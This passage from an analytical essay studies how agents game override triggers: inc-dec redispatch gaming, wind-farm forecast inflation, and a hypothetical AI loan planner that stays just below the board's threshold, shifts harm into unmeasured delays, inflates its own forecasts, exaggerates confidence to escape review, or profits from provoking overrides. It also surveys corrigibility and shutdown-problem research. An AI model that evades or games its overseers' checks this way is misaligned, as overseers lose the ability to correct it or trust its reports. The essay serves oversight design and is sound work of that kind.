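This differs from the table, where a low maximum surge appears to keep drivers online, because the table assumes that customers will pay any fare. Suppose instead that there are two customers on average, the base fare is still $10, and each dollar of surge drives away 3% of customers. With a maximum surge of $20, a driver who logs off alone raises the fare to $20 and cuts demand to 1.4 customers. The online driver takes the first customer, so the offline driver can expect only $8, less than the $10 he would have earned by staying online. If the other driver has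 already logged off, a driver can expect $20 by staying online and $12 by logging off too. Both drivers therefore stay online.

If Uber caps the surge at $3, few customers leave. Logging off alone now earns $10.47 instead of $10, and joining a driver who has already logged off earns $11.83 instead of $11.50, so both drivers log off. The higher surge had deterred them because it would have driven away their customers. Emergency credit has no customers to drive away, so a smaller reward in the relief-credit example would only narrow the manipulation range.

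### Power stations paid not to produce

In much of Europe, an auction held the day before delivery sets a single electricity price for a whole zone, often a country. The auction ignores the limits of power lines inside the zone. If the resulting schedule would overload a line, the grid operator has one plant reduce its output and another, on the far side of the bottleneck, increase it. This correction, called redispatch, resembles an override more closely than an insurance payout does, because an operator replaces part of an automatically generated plan when a measurable condition appears.

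Power plant operators who foresee the correction can profit by making it larger. Hirth and Schlecht analysed this as the increase-decrease (inc-dec) game in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*. An invented example shows how it works.

Suppose all the customers in a zone live in the south and use 120 megawatts (MW), while the line from north to south can carry only 50 MW. The north has 60 MW of cheap plants, which cost £20 per megawatt-hour to run, and 40 MW of old plants, which cost £60. Southern plants cost £50 and set the price for the zone because some of them are always needed.

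If everyone offers power at cost, the old plants sell nothing, and the auction schedules 60 MW in the north and 60 MW in the south. That overloads the line by 10 MW, so the operator asks the cheap plants to produce 10 MW less. They have already sold this power at £50 and hand back the £20 they save by not producing it. The operator then buys 10 MW in the south at £50. The correction costs £30 per megawatt-hour, or £300 for the hour.

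The owners of the old plants now notice that northern producers can sell at £50 and buy back at £20. They offer their 40 MW to the auction at a very low price, although it would cost them £60 to produce. The offer succeeds, and the overload grows to 50 MW.

| | Offers at cost | Old plants play the game |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled output, north and south | 60 and 60 MW | 100 and 20 MW |
| Overload on the line | 10 MW | 50 MW |
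| Operator's cost for the hour | £300 | £1,500 |
| Actual output, north and south | 50 and 70 MW | 50 and 70 MW |

The same plants end up running, but the operator pays £1,200 more, all of it to the old plants, which earn £30 on each of their 40 MW without producing anything.

No plant in this example needs to be large or have a partner. Each megawatt earns £30 whatever other plants do, as long as they don't move the two prices, so there is no free-rider problem. Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, makes the same point, and adds that a plant with local market power can earn more by pushing down the price at which it buys its power back. It is disputed how much the game depends on local market power. Holmberg reports that Palovic, Brandstätt and colleagues (2021), in *Strategisches Verhalten bei marktbasiertem Redispatch*, argue that inc-dec gaming would be a much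 smaller problem in practice without it.

*Stochastic Mean Field Game for Strategic Bidding of Consumers* (2024) studies local markets that pay electricity users to cut their consumption, and distinguishes fake schedules from truly modified ones. A user who submits a fake schedule never intends to follow it, because the grid operator will pay for a reduction anyway. The risk of manipulation is greatest where the operator cannot verify firms' plans. Dutch redispatch depends on baselines that firms report themselves, which *Risk-Aware Congestion Management with Capacity Limitation Contracts and Redispatch* (2025) identifies as a source of gaming risk. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (2025) points out that manipulated baselines inflate the congestion the operator expects, and therefore the redispatch it orders.

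The game can also make the underlying congestion worse. Holmberg explains that it raises plants' profits in places that already have too much power, which encourages investors to build there. In the terms of the relief-credit example, false schedules add to m, and plants built in those places raise s.

### How much redispatch gaming costs

The most notorious case was in California. After liberalising its electricity industry in the late 1990s, the state divided the market into two zones and used market-based redispatch within each. According to the Hertie School's *EU proposal on overloaded power lines would invite gaming*, which summarises the work of Hirth and Schlecht, companies including Enron played the inc-dec game there. By 1999, regulators had concluded that the design was flawed. Gaming contributed to the crisis of 2000–01, when the state suffered blackouts. In 2009 California moved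 to nodal pricing, under which prices vary by location to reflect the limits of the power lines.

Better figures exist for Britain, where congestion on the lines between Scotland and England became a serious problem after the two electricity markets merged in 2005. Holmberg cites a 2011 estimate by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, that inc-dec gaming there had added £19–36 million to redispatch costs. Ofgem put the cost of gaming that relied on market power at £106–115 million. On these figures, inc-dec gaming, which was open to any small producer, accounted for at most about a quarter of the total. In 2012 Ofgem introduced a licence condition that penalises bids yielding "excessive benefits".

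More recent British evidence concerns wind farms, which the grid operator pays to switch off when the grid can't carry all their power. Energy Voice explains that these payments depend on the farms' own forecasts of what they would have generated. If the operator switches a farm off completely, there is no actual output to check the forecast against, so a farm that overstates its forecast by a quarter appears to have wasted a quarter more power and can collect more.

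Bloomberg analysed 30 million market records and found many forecasts of wind farm output that looked too high. City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions* reports that 40 of the 121 wind farms analysed had overstated their output, 27 of them by at least 20%. It puts the cost to consumers at about £51 million since 2018. Holmberg attributes a far higher estimate, about £100 million a year, to the same Bloomberg article. The lower figure is more credible because Energy Voice also puts the total since 2018 in the tens of millions of pounds.

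Random forecasting errors would tend to cancel out over several years, so a persistent overstatement is suspicious, but it could also come from a poor forecasting model that the owner had no reason to fix. Ofgem opened an investigation into the forecasting claims. A month later it announced a £5.53 million penalty for Dorenell, a Scottish wind farm whose forecasts, according to Energy Voice, had been about 26% too high from 2018 to June 2023. The penalty is not proof of the forecasting claims, because it was for charging too much to reduce output. Ofgem's inquiry into the Moray East wind farm, which Energymagz describes, also concerns excessive prices.

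The sums at stake have grown. *Cost of switching off wind farms passes £1.5bn, topping 2025 total* (Young, 2026) reports an estimate by the supplier Octopus Energy that wind-farm constraint costs in Britain had reached £1.51 billion by early October 2026, including a record £404.3 million in September. The figure shows how much money depends on the rule but doesn't separate out the share due to gaming, and most of it could well be honest payment for real congestion.

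The same difficulty arises in Italy, where the cost of redispatch and similar measures fell from €1.47 billion in 2020 to €63 million in 2022, according to Holmberg. Italy had upgraded its grid, redrawn its zones and improved its forecasts. Holmberg thinks that less congestion left less room for gaming, which reduced congestion further. This is plausible, but these totals don't show how much of the drop came from less gaming and how much from engineers removing congestion.

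Projections for countries that have not yet adopted market-based redispatch vary widely. Germany pays plants a regulated amount that covers their estimated costs, so they have little to gain from the game. Holmberg cites an estimate by Hirth and others that switching to market prices would raise German redispatch volumes by 300–700%, to four to eight times their present level. This projected increase is similar in size to the one in the invented example.

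*Paper on redispatching* (2024), from the Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER), warns of opportunities "that rational agents will eventually exploit". By contrast, the consultancy DNV GL's *Market-Based Redispatch in the Distribution Grid* (2020) argues that good design, monitoring and the uncertainties of local networks can contain the problem. NODES, which runs marketplaces of this kind, commissioned the DNV GL report and so had an interest in its conclusion, but the report's argument about uncertainty still deserves attention. Holmberg lists similar reasons from Bjørndalen (2020) for expecting less gaming in local grids: their operators are hard to predict, can usually reinforce a line sooner, and redispatch much less power.

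In the invented example, the old plants were certain that the line would be overloaded. If the operator had not needed the correction, the plants would have had to produce at £60 the power they had sold at £50, or buy it from someone else. They gain £30 when they are right and lose £10 when they are wrong, so they break even if they are right a quarter of the time. Uncertainty deters them only if congestion is rare or the loss is large, so a bottleneck that everyone can predict is probably the worst case.

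### Firms that seek trade protection

The injury test in trade law resembles the relief-credit index most closely, because in both cases firms get help by showing measurable distress. The American, Canadian and European studies of earnings management described earlier found that firms seeking protection reported lower profits. The studies tested what firms put in their accounts, not whether firms also cut output, changed prices or laid off workers to qualify for antidumping or safeguard protection. (A safeguard is temporary protection against a surge in imports, whether or not the imports are unfairly priced.) Leidy and Hoekman's theory also predicts these changes in how firms operate, but the studies can't confirm that prediction.

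It is harder to test whether a firm changed its operations to gain protection than whether it changed its accounts. A manager who uses accruals to lower reported profit leaves the cash in the bank unchanged, so a researcher can compare profit with cash. When a firm closes a production line, its sales, employment and cash may all fall together. A convincing test would need to compare the firm with similar ones that faced the same imports but had no chance of protection. Even then, the firm might have planned to close the line anyway and only brought the date forward.

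The evidence from trade is therefore reasonably good for falsified distress but much weaker for staged distress. So if a relief scheme had no proven cases of staging, that would be little evidence that none had occurred.

### From payment rules to an AI planner

None of the court records and studies described here documents firms setting off an override of an AI planner. The ride-hailing case is closest in one respect, because an algorithm sets prices for drivers who anticipate its behaviour, but the surge is the algorithm's own response and no human steps in. In redispatch, an operator does step in, but to correct a schedule produced by an auction that only adds up bids. The private incentives in these cases apply to an AI planner more readily than the institutions do, because firms weigh the same reward and cost whether relief comes from an insurer or a human board.

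Unlike an automatic rule, a board can look at an odd reading and decline to act. The rainfall policy paid on the recorded figure alone. How much protection a board's discretion offers depends on what the board suspects. Experienced weather staff who saw cut wires and blocked gauges at first thought the equipment was faulty.

A manufactured override may also distort the planner's later forecasts, a harm that a false insurance claim does not cause. The rainfall policy compares each season with a long-run average, which two months of false data would barely change. A planner that learns from recent data could treat staged late payments as real and forecast more distress the following year. It might then offer more generous ordinary terms, and firms would benefit long after the emergency relief had ended. The higher forecast would also make the next trigger harder to reach, because the index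 measures distress beyond what the planner forecast. Which effect is larger depends on how the planner uses its forecast to set terms.

How often agents can attempt a trigger also matters. Drivers at Reagan National could try for a surge several times in one evening and learn each time whether the others would join in. Farms and firms in a relief scheme may face a bad season only once in several years, so they get less practice at acting together, but the board also has few past cases to compare with a suspicious one.

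## How a planner comes to stay just inside the threshold

A relief-credit planner that loses when the board steps in has a reason to avoid readings of 16, but that doesn't give it a reason to treat the region well. Often the best way to avoid those readings is to go almost as far as it would have gone anyway and stop just short of 16.

### The best policy under a limit

Suppose the planner's objective rewards it for saving public money, and the published formula lets it choose, within limits, how strict to make its loans. Its deviation, d, is how much stricter its terms are than the board would have chosen, on a scale from 0 to 20. Each unit of d saves one unit of money and adds one point to the index. Events that the planner cannot foresee add a random amount to the index, equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2. If the board steps in, the planner keeps what it has saved but loses L.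 In this example, the firms do not manipulate anything, and an outside office issues the forecast against which the index measures distress.

Up to d = 14, the noise can't push the reading past 16, so the board leaves the planner alone. Between 14 and 18, the chance of an override is (d − 14)/4, and the planner's expected payoff is

d − L × (d − 14)/4.

Each further unit of d gains the planner 1 but loses it L/4, so if L is above 4, it does worse anywhere in this range than at 14. Its only other serious option is to go to 20 and accept that an override is certain, for a payoff of 20 − L. That payoff is less than 14 when L is above 6, so the planner then stops at exactly 14. The table shows its payoffs when L is 10.

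| Deviation d | Chance of an override | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 12 |
| 14 | 0% | 14 |
| 15 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 16 | 50% | 11 |
| 18 | 100% | 8 |
| 20 | 100% | 10 |

Without noise, the planner would stop just below 16. With noise, it stops at 14, which gives the board a margin of two points but is still as far as the planner can safely go. A heavier penalty doesn't widen the margin, because a planner that loses 1,000 from an override also chooses 14. If the noise instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the planner accepts a small risk of an override. When the penalty L is 10, it chooses about 14.3, and the board steps in about one season in twenty. Raising L to 100 moves the planner back only to about 13.3.

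The terms are 14 units too strict every season. This still looks like success to the board, because readings stay between 12 and 16 and the board never has to act.

The trigger affects the planner's choice only if the planner would otherwise go past the limit. If its savings peaked at d = 9, it would choose 9 with or without a trigger. When the trigger does affect the choice, the planner will usually stop at the limit, just as a government barred from running a deficit above 3% of national income has a reason to budget for slightly less than 3%.

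Matters are worse when the planner can foresee some of the bad luck. If it knows that a drought will add 5 points to the index, it can only go to d = 9 before it risks an override. In a calm season it goes to 14. The index then averages 14 in both seasons, because the planner uses up whatever room good weather leaves. Readings close to 16, which the board chose as the mark of an exceptional season, have therefore become normal.

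The planner also gives up more by holding back in a bad season. After the drought, it would give up 11 units by stopping at 9 instead of going to 20, but it would lose only 10 from an override, so it goes to 20. Firms then face the strictest terms when they are weakest. The board can prevent this by cancelling the planner's savings whenever it overrides the planner, because the planner then gains nothing by going to 20.

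### Harm that the index does not record

Suppose the planner can also save money by delaying loan decisions, that the index does not record these delays, and that the planner aims to save 20 units in total. Firms lose 1 for each unit it saves through strict terms and 2 for each unit it saves through delay, because a loan that arrives after sowing is of little use. Delays also bring complaints that the planner has to process, so without a trigger it uses only strict terms and firms lose 20. With the trigger, it saves 14 units through strict terms and 6 through delay, and firms lose 14 + 12 = 26. The average reading falls from 20 to 14, but firms' losses rise by 30%.

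The trigger would have reduced total harm if delay had cost firms less than 1 per unit. So a designer needs to know what the planner would do instead and whether that is worse than the behaviour the index discourages.

Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, describe the general problem. Someone tells a machine to minimise f(x) but cares about f(x) + z, having left out z because it was unknown or too complicated to specify. The machine may then reduce f(x) by making z as large as possible. Their example is EURISKO, a program that entered a naval war game in 1981 and beat its human opponents by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of its fleet could outmanoeuvre theirs. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, but EURISKO found new loopholes and won again.

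The board could respond in the same way as the organisers, by adding delays to the index. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain why this kind of patch is unlikely to be enough. In their example, an AI system gains by deceiving its programmers, so they add a penalty for deception. The system still gains by misleading them in ways that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover, so the penalty encourages it to search for them. Adding delays would still help in the relief-credit example if delay were the only serious alternative, but it would help less if the planner made hundreds of small decisions about each loan.

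### A planner that writes its own forecast

The example so far relied on an outside office for the forecast, but in the relief-credit scheme as first described, the planner issues it.

Suppose distress would be 30 on the terms the board prefers, and the planner makes its terms stricter by the full 20. Observed distress is then about 50. If the planner forecast 30, the reading is 20 and the board steps in. If it had raised its forecast by 6 points, to 36, the reading would be 14 and the board would do nothing.

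The higher forecast can be honest. A planner that knows what its terms will do to the region should forecast 50. The reading would then be close to zero, because the index measures only forecasting errors and the forecast already includes the harm. Scoring the planner on forecast accuracy makes the problem worse, because a forecast of 50 scores better than one of 30.

A planner can also reduce its errors by avoiding decisions whose results are hard to predict. It might refuse loans to new firms, since it has little data on them. Its forecasts would improve and the index would fall, but the region would have fewer new firms.

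### Learning without intent

None of this requires the planner to represent the board or to have a plan for avoiding it. Suppose it learns by trial and error, making small changes to its terms and keeping the changes that raise its average score. With the payoffs in the table, a planner that starts at 12 moves up to 14, and one that starts at 16 moves down to 14. All it needs is a record of its scores. (One that starts above 18 climbs to 20, because small changes never show it that 14 is better. The planner's starting point can therefore decide which of the two outcomes the board gets.)

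The people in charge can produce the same result even if the planner learns nothing. If a ministry tries several versions and retires the ones that set off overrides, it will end up with versions that stay inside the threshold. Some may stay inside it because they treat firms well, but others will stop at 14.

In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI agents that report their confidence before they act. They show that when reporting higher confidence gives an agent more freedom to act, the payoffs favour exaggeration. Under stated conditions, deliberate calculation, step-by-step training and evolutionary selection all lead to exaggerated reports. They describe the agent's "strategic" report as a modelling convenience, because training can produce the exaggeration even if the agent never compares what it believes with what it says.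 A board that inspects a planner's reasoning for signs of evasion may therefore find none, even when the evasion is severe.

### Lohmann's central banker

Staying just inside a limit can also be what the people who set it intended. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) considers a government that appoints a conservative central banker, one who cares more about low inflation than the government does. The appointment lowers average inflation because the public does not expect such a banker to create surprise inflation. But the banker also does too little to support output when something goes wrong. Lohmann proposes that the government keep the power to dismiss him, but suffer a loss if it does so. In ordinary times the loss would outweigh the benefit of dismissing him, so he follows his own preferences. When an extreme shock hits, dismissal becomes a real threat, and he gives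 way.

In an invented example, the government wants a response of u to a shock of size u, while the banker prefers u/2. The government's loss is g² if the response falls short by g and 9 if it dismisses the banker, so it tolerates a shortfall of at most 3. After a shock of 4, the banker can respond with the 2 he prefers, because the shortfall is only 2. After a shock of 10, he prefers 5 but responds with 7, which leaves a shortfall of exactly 3 and lets him keep his job. The government therefore gets a larger response than it would from a banker it could not dismiss.

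In every extreme state, this banker is on the boundary, just like the planner at d = 14. The arrangement works because the boundary depends on the government's own loss, so he can't satisfy the government by moving the harm somewhere else, as the planner does when it delays loans. His stubbornness in ordinary times is also useful, since the government chose him for it, whereas nobody chose the relief planner's tendency to make terms too strict.

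Staying inside the threshold is harmful only when the indicator misses something that matters. If the index captured all the harm to firms, a planner that stopped at 14 would be doing what the board had asked, and the board could protect firms better by lowering the threshold. In that case, the board should set the threshold at a level of harm it would accept every season, because the planner may well cause that much every season.

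### Making the planner indifferent

A designer could instead try to make the planner indifferent to whether the board steps in. AI safety researchers have studied a starker version of this task, called the shutdown problem. Thornley (2024) describes the aim as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

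Soares and colleagues prove that the simplest idea, giving the agent a fixed payoff whenever someone presses the button, can fail. The agent will give up something else it values to prevent the press if the payoff is too low, or to cause the press if the payoff is too high.

A planner could easily end up with an incentive to be overridden. Suppose its auditors ignore its results in any season when the board intervenes and give it a neutral score of 10 instead. If it expects to score only 4 in a bad season, it gains from setting off the trigger as long as doing so loses it less than 6 points. It could issue a forecast that is too optimistic, or make its terms harsh enough to cause real distress. The planner and the firms would then push the index in the same direction. Soares and colleagues warn of the extreme case, in which an agent that can't press its own button does deliberate harm so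 that its programmers will press it.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, looked for a payoff between these extremes. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI would have a reason to seize the detonator, and one that was indifferent to the explosion would not. Soares and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. Let a be what the agent does before anyone decides whether to press the button, U_N its normal objective, and U_S an objective that rewards it for shutting down properly. The agent receives

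U_N if nobody presses the button, and

U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

The first part of f(a) gives the agent the payoff it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second part subtracts the payoff it expects from shutting down. Its total expected payoff is then the same whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up even a small amount of payoff to change the chance of a press. By the time someone presses the button, f(a) is fixed, and the agent does best by shutting down properly.

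A relief planner with this objective would choose d = 20, because the compensation ensures that it loses nothing from an override. The index would reach 16 and the board would step in. The board would gain an undistorted reading but lose the restraint that Lohmann's arrangement relies on. An indifferent planner therefore suits a board that can act quickly and well, but a slow board might be better off with a planner that loses something when overridden.

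The formula also gives the agent an incentive to control when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that will gain 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. If it first builds a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] rises to 10. The formula credits the agent with 10 after tails as well, so its expected payoff doubles.

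The same reasoning applies with good and bad seasons in place of heads and tails. A planner with this objective gains by manufacturing a trigger in every bad season, because the formula then credits it with the results of a good one. Soares and colleagues suggest that calculating the compensation from what would have happened, rather than from what the agent should infer from an unpressed button, might solve this.

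They consider a second fault harder to fix. The agent will not give up anything, however small, to make sure the systems it builds also obey the button. For example, if a planner writes new software to process loan applications, it has no reason to spend even an hour making sure the software still reports late payments to the board.

Much depends on how the compensation is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that compensates the agent with what it would expect to gain once it has reached the point where someone can press the button. The agent will then avoid that point for any slight benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's computing resources. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims that a later design meets six requirements, including shutting down properly and not tampering with the button. The claim depends on physical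 safeguards and on a normal objective that contains no explicit incentive to manipulate the button. These conditions are easier to meet for a real button, which is separate from the agent's work, than for the relief planner, which moves the index every time it sets its terms.

A related method applies to planners that learn. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes work by Orseau and Armstrong (2016), who treat an override as an interruption that temporarily changes what the agent does. With some limits on how often interruptions occur, certain learning methods then find the same policy they would have found without any. This would stop a planner from learning to avoid overrides, but, like indifference, it would also stop the planner from learning restraint from them.

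### Planners that are unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a different approach, in which the agent gains from human control because it can learn from it. In their game, a robot serves a human but doesn't know how much a planned action is worth to her. This value, U, may be negative. The robot can act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

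A rational human lets the robot continue only if U is positive, so waiting gives the robot every good outcome and none of the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. They compare this to the value of information, because the robot learns something about U from the human's decision that it could not have worked out itself.

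The argument fails if the decision to switch off the robot has nothing to do with U, because the robot then has no reason to preserve the switch. This matters for observable triggers because firms that manipulate the index weaken the link between an override and a real error.

This example uses the earlier figures for the manipulation range. Suppose the planner's only objective is the region's welfare. Its rule raises welfare by 10 in a season when the rule is right and lowers it by 10 when the rule is wrong, and an override brings the result to 0. The rule is wrong when the true state is 16 or more, which happens in 20% of seasons.

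| Arrangement | Seasons with an override | Average value per season |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0% | 6 |
| Trigger that nobody manipulates | 20% | 8 |
| Firms manipulate over a range of 4 | 40% | 6 |
| Firms manipulate over a range of 6.9 | 54.5% | 4.55 |

A planner with this objective would keep the trigger if nobody manipulated it. If firms manipulate it over a range of 4, the planner gains nothing from it. If relief lasts three years and the range grows to 6.9, the region would be better off if the planner kept the index below 16. Firms' gaming can therefore give even a planner with the right objective a reason to evade its own override.

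Other kinds of human error have a similar effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In their model, the robot prefers to wait when it is very uncertain and the human makes few mistakes, and prefers to act when it is more certain and the human makes many. A designer can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that underestimates what it knows is less useful. The result also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

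The game also changes when it is partially observed, so that the planner and the board have different information. Suppose the planner's rule is wrong in three out of four cases where the reading is 17. The board sees only the reading, so it is right to override, because leaving the rule in place would be worth −5 on average. The planner also sees the banks' records, which show that in the remaining cases a computer fault delayed the payments. In those cases, it knows that its rule is worth 10 and that the board is about to suspend it. The planner therefore does better by keeping the reading below 16, even though it and the board have the same goal and both reason correctly.

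This conflict would disappear if the board could inspect the banks' records too. If it has to rely on the planner's account of them, it needs a way to tell whether that account is true.

### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to "play" (act on its own) or "ask", and at the same time a human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can replace the agent's action or shut it down only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on the agent having a reason to ask.

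Overman and Bayati's main result gives conditions under which more autonomy for the agent does no harm. The interaction must be a Markov potential game, in which a single shared function tracks how each player's payoff changes when that player alone changes strategy. The human must also gain no separate benefit from being asked more often, which they call the ask-burden assumption. If the agent then gains by switching from asking to playing, the shared function must have risen. The human's payoff changes by the same amount plus a remainder, which can't be negative under the ask-burden assumption, so the switch can't make the human worse off.

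Designers can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the human the same reward, which penalizes unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. But if each player's reward also contains a private part of at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for one unsafe action in the first experiment. The actual loss may be much smaller.

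In that experiment, an agent crosses a grid along a route it learned before lava appeared there. The agent learned to ask as it approached the lava, and the simulated human learned to oversee it there. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and interventions fell from about 50% of steps to 28%. The players still avoided all unsafe moves when Overman and Bayati gave them different costs.

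A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Two language models, one playing the human, learned to coordinate on when to ask and when to oversee. This shows that the incentives can be learned, but not how a real board would respond.

Both experiments penalize the agent for the unsafe action itself, which the designers had identified beforehand. For the relief planner, that would mean penalizing all the harm it does to firms, including harm from delays. A shared reward based on the index would bring back the original problem, because the planner would learn that it doesn't need to ask as long as the index stays below 16.

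### Planners that report their own confidence

A board could also require the planner to report its confidence in each decision, and review only the decisions where the reported confidence falls below a set level. The planner's own report is then the indicator. Lovén and colleagues study this arrangement. Their agent loses points for inaccurate reports and benefits whenever it can act without review.

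Let p be the true chance that a decision succeeds, r the chance that the agent reports, and T the level at which the board approves decisions without review. An inaccurate report costs the agent w(r − p)², and approval is worth B. An agent whose true confidence is below T either reports honestly and goes to review, or raises its report to exactly T. It does better by raising the report when

w(T − p)² < B, that is, when T − p < √(B/w).

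The same manipulation range applies here, with the agent in place of the firms. If B/w is 0.04, the range is 0.2. If T is 90%, every agent whose true confidence is between 70% and 90% reports 90%, while an agent that is 60% confident reports 60%.

Lovén and colleagues call the result a trilemma. A board would like the agent to choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without review. If the agent can't be confident about some of the most useful actions, it can't do all three. It can be useful and accurate but submit to review, be useful and unreviewed but exaggerate its confidence, or be accurate and unreviewed but choose safer, less useful actions. For example, a relief planner that is accurate and unreviewed might lend only to firms that hardly need the money.

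The board can correct for exaggeration if it knows the range. To approve only decisions with a true chance of success of at least 75%, it can set T at 95%. Agents at 75% or above will then find it worthwhile to report 95%, and those below will not. Lovén and colleagues prove that such a sharp threshold gives the board the best possible result if the stakes are the same for every decision. But to approve only decisions with a chance of at least 90%, the board would have to set T at 110%, which is impossible. Even with T at 100%, agents that are 80% confident will claim certainty, and the board will approve decisions it wanted to review.

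These results use a strict definition of accuracy, under which the report must be right for each decision. The usual checks are weaker and test only whether, for example, 90% of the decisions that the agent called 90% certain turned out well. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time could pass such a check by reporting 90% for every decision. Every decision would then clear a threshold of 90%, and the reports would not help the board choose which ones to review.

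Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on language models in 540 experimental configurations, then on two more families of models, and found the kind of exaggeration they expected. They caution that their measurement method inflates the largest effects.

They propose two remedies. In one, the agent must pass difficult decisions to a competent person or system, and an outside mechanism enforces this commitment because the agent would still gain by exaggerating. In the other, a separate "critic" reports the confidence level and earns points only for accuracy, so it gains nothing from approval. For the relief planner, the critic could be an office that sees all of the planner's data but has no stake in how much money the planner saves. The office's estimates would have to be very accurate, because even small errors would let through some decisions just below the threshold.

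## How an anticipated trigger changes behaviour and weakens commitment

Firms in the relief-credit region set their reserves before they know whether the season will be bad, so the amount they hold depends on how often they expect the board to step in with better terms. If they expect the board to step in often enough, they will run down their reserves even if the planner never departs from its formula.

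### How the promise fails

Suppose each firm can either stay cautious or build up exposure, which makes it fragile. Compared with a cautious firm, a fragile firm is on average 3 better off in a season with emergency relief and 1 worse off in a season without it. If relief comes with probability p, fragility pays when

3p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 25%.

As before, the threshold is 16, and the true state s is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 when firms are cautious. If nobody manipulates the index, the trigger fires in 20% of seasons. A firm that turned fragile would lose 0.2 a season on average, so firms stay cautious and the promise holds.

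If firms can manipulate the index over a range of 4, the trigger fires in 40% of seasons. A firm then gains 0.6 a season by being fragile, so every firm becomes fragile. In this example, their fragility adds 2 to every true state, which puts it between 2 and 22. The trigger then fires in 50% of seasons.

| Firms' behaviour | Real distress | Manufactured triggers | All firings | Average gain from fragility |
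|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, no manipulation | 20% | 0% | 20% | −0.2 |
| Cautious, with manipulation | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Fragile, with manipulation | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Fragile, no manipulation | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0.2 |

The last row matters most to a board that discovers the manipulation late. Even if its auditors catch every falsified report and every staged late payment from then on, the trigger will still fire in 30% of seasons, because the remaining distress is real. That is above 25%, so firms stay fragile and ending the manipulation doesn't restore the promise it broke.

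### Two outcomes that confirm themselves

The promise can fail even if nobody manipulates the index. Relief comes in 20% of seasons if every firm is cautious and in 30% if every firm is fragile. In either case, each firm does best to do what the others do, so both outcomes are stable and the same trigger can produce either. The same is true in Farhi and Tirole's model of banks that hold no spare cash because they expect a rescue.

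The region's outcome depends on what firms believe about one another. If a share q of the firms is fragile and raises the true state in proportion, the trigger fires in 20% + 10% × q of seasons. This frequency exceeds 25% once more than half the firms are fragile, so a rumour that most firms have run down their reserves could lead most firms to do so.

How exposed the promise is depends on how much fragility adds to the true state and on the manipulation range. Without manipulation, the fragile outcome can sustain itself only if universal fragility adds more than 1 point to the true state. The cautious outcome disappears once the manipulation range exceeds 1, because firings then pass 25% even if every firm starts out cautious. The range in the example is 4, so the board would have to reduce it to 1 or less to save the promise.

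### Obstfeld's exchange-rate trap

Obstfeld found the same kind of trap in a model of a government that promises to hold its exchange rate fixed but may devalue in an emergency. Workers agree their wages in advance and ask for more if they expect the currency to lose value. If the government then holds the rate, high wages reduce employment. The shortfall from the government's employment target is proportional to

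φ + k + u,

where φ is the devaluation that workers expect on average, k is a permanent gap between the target and what the labour market delivers, and u is a shock. The policymaker pays a fixed personal cost for devaluing, such as a loss of political standing. He therefore devalues only when the sum reaches some level κ, which is higher if the cost is higher.

When expected devaluation rises by one point, the shock needed to make the policymaker devalue falls by one point. Devaluations therefore become more frequent, which can justify the expectation. Two outcomes are possible in one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, where k is 1.5% and society has set the policymaker's cost at exactly the level that the best escape clause requires.

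| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Rate fixed for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected devaluation per period | 0.48% | 1.75% | 0% |
| Shock that leads to devaluation | 1.44% | 0.17% | none |
| Chance of devaluation | 13.5% | 44.6% | 0% |
| Loss to society | 190% | 265% | 216% |

The loss is the percentage by which shocks would have to become more variable to do the same harm to a government that could commit perfectly. In both outcomes, φ, k and the critical shock add up to about 3.42%, so the policymaker is following the same rule. The escape clause does better than a permanently fixed rate if people expect the policymaker to use it sparingly, and worse otherwise.

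A policymaker who cares more about inflation doesn't necessarily avoid the trap. When Obstfeld made the policymaker somewhat less willing to devalue, a third outcome appeared. By his formulas, the chance of devaluation is about 13% in the best outcome, 83% in the middle one and 99% in the worst. He found an example with a single outcome only when he also halved k and made the policymaker much less accommodating.

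The damage continues in periods when the government keeps its promise. Wage setters still allow for a devaluation that doesn't come, so unemployment is higher than it needs to be. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy around 1990, though he also mentioned its large public debt as a reason for doubt about its policies. Firms in the relief-credit region likewise remain fragile in seasons without relief, when fragility harms them most.

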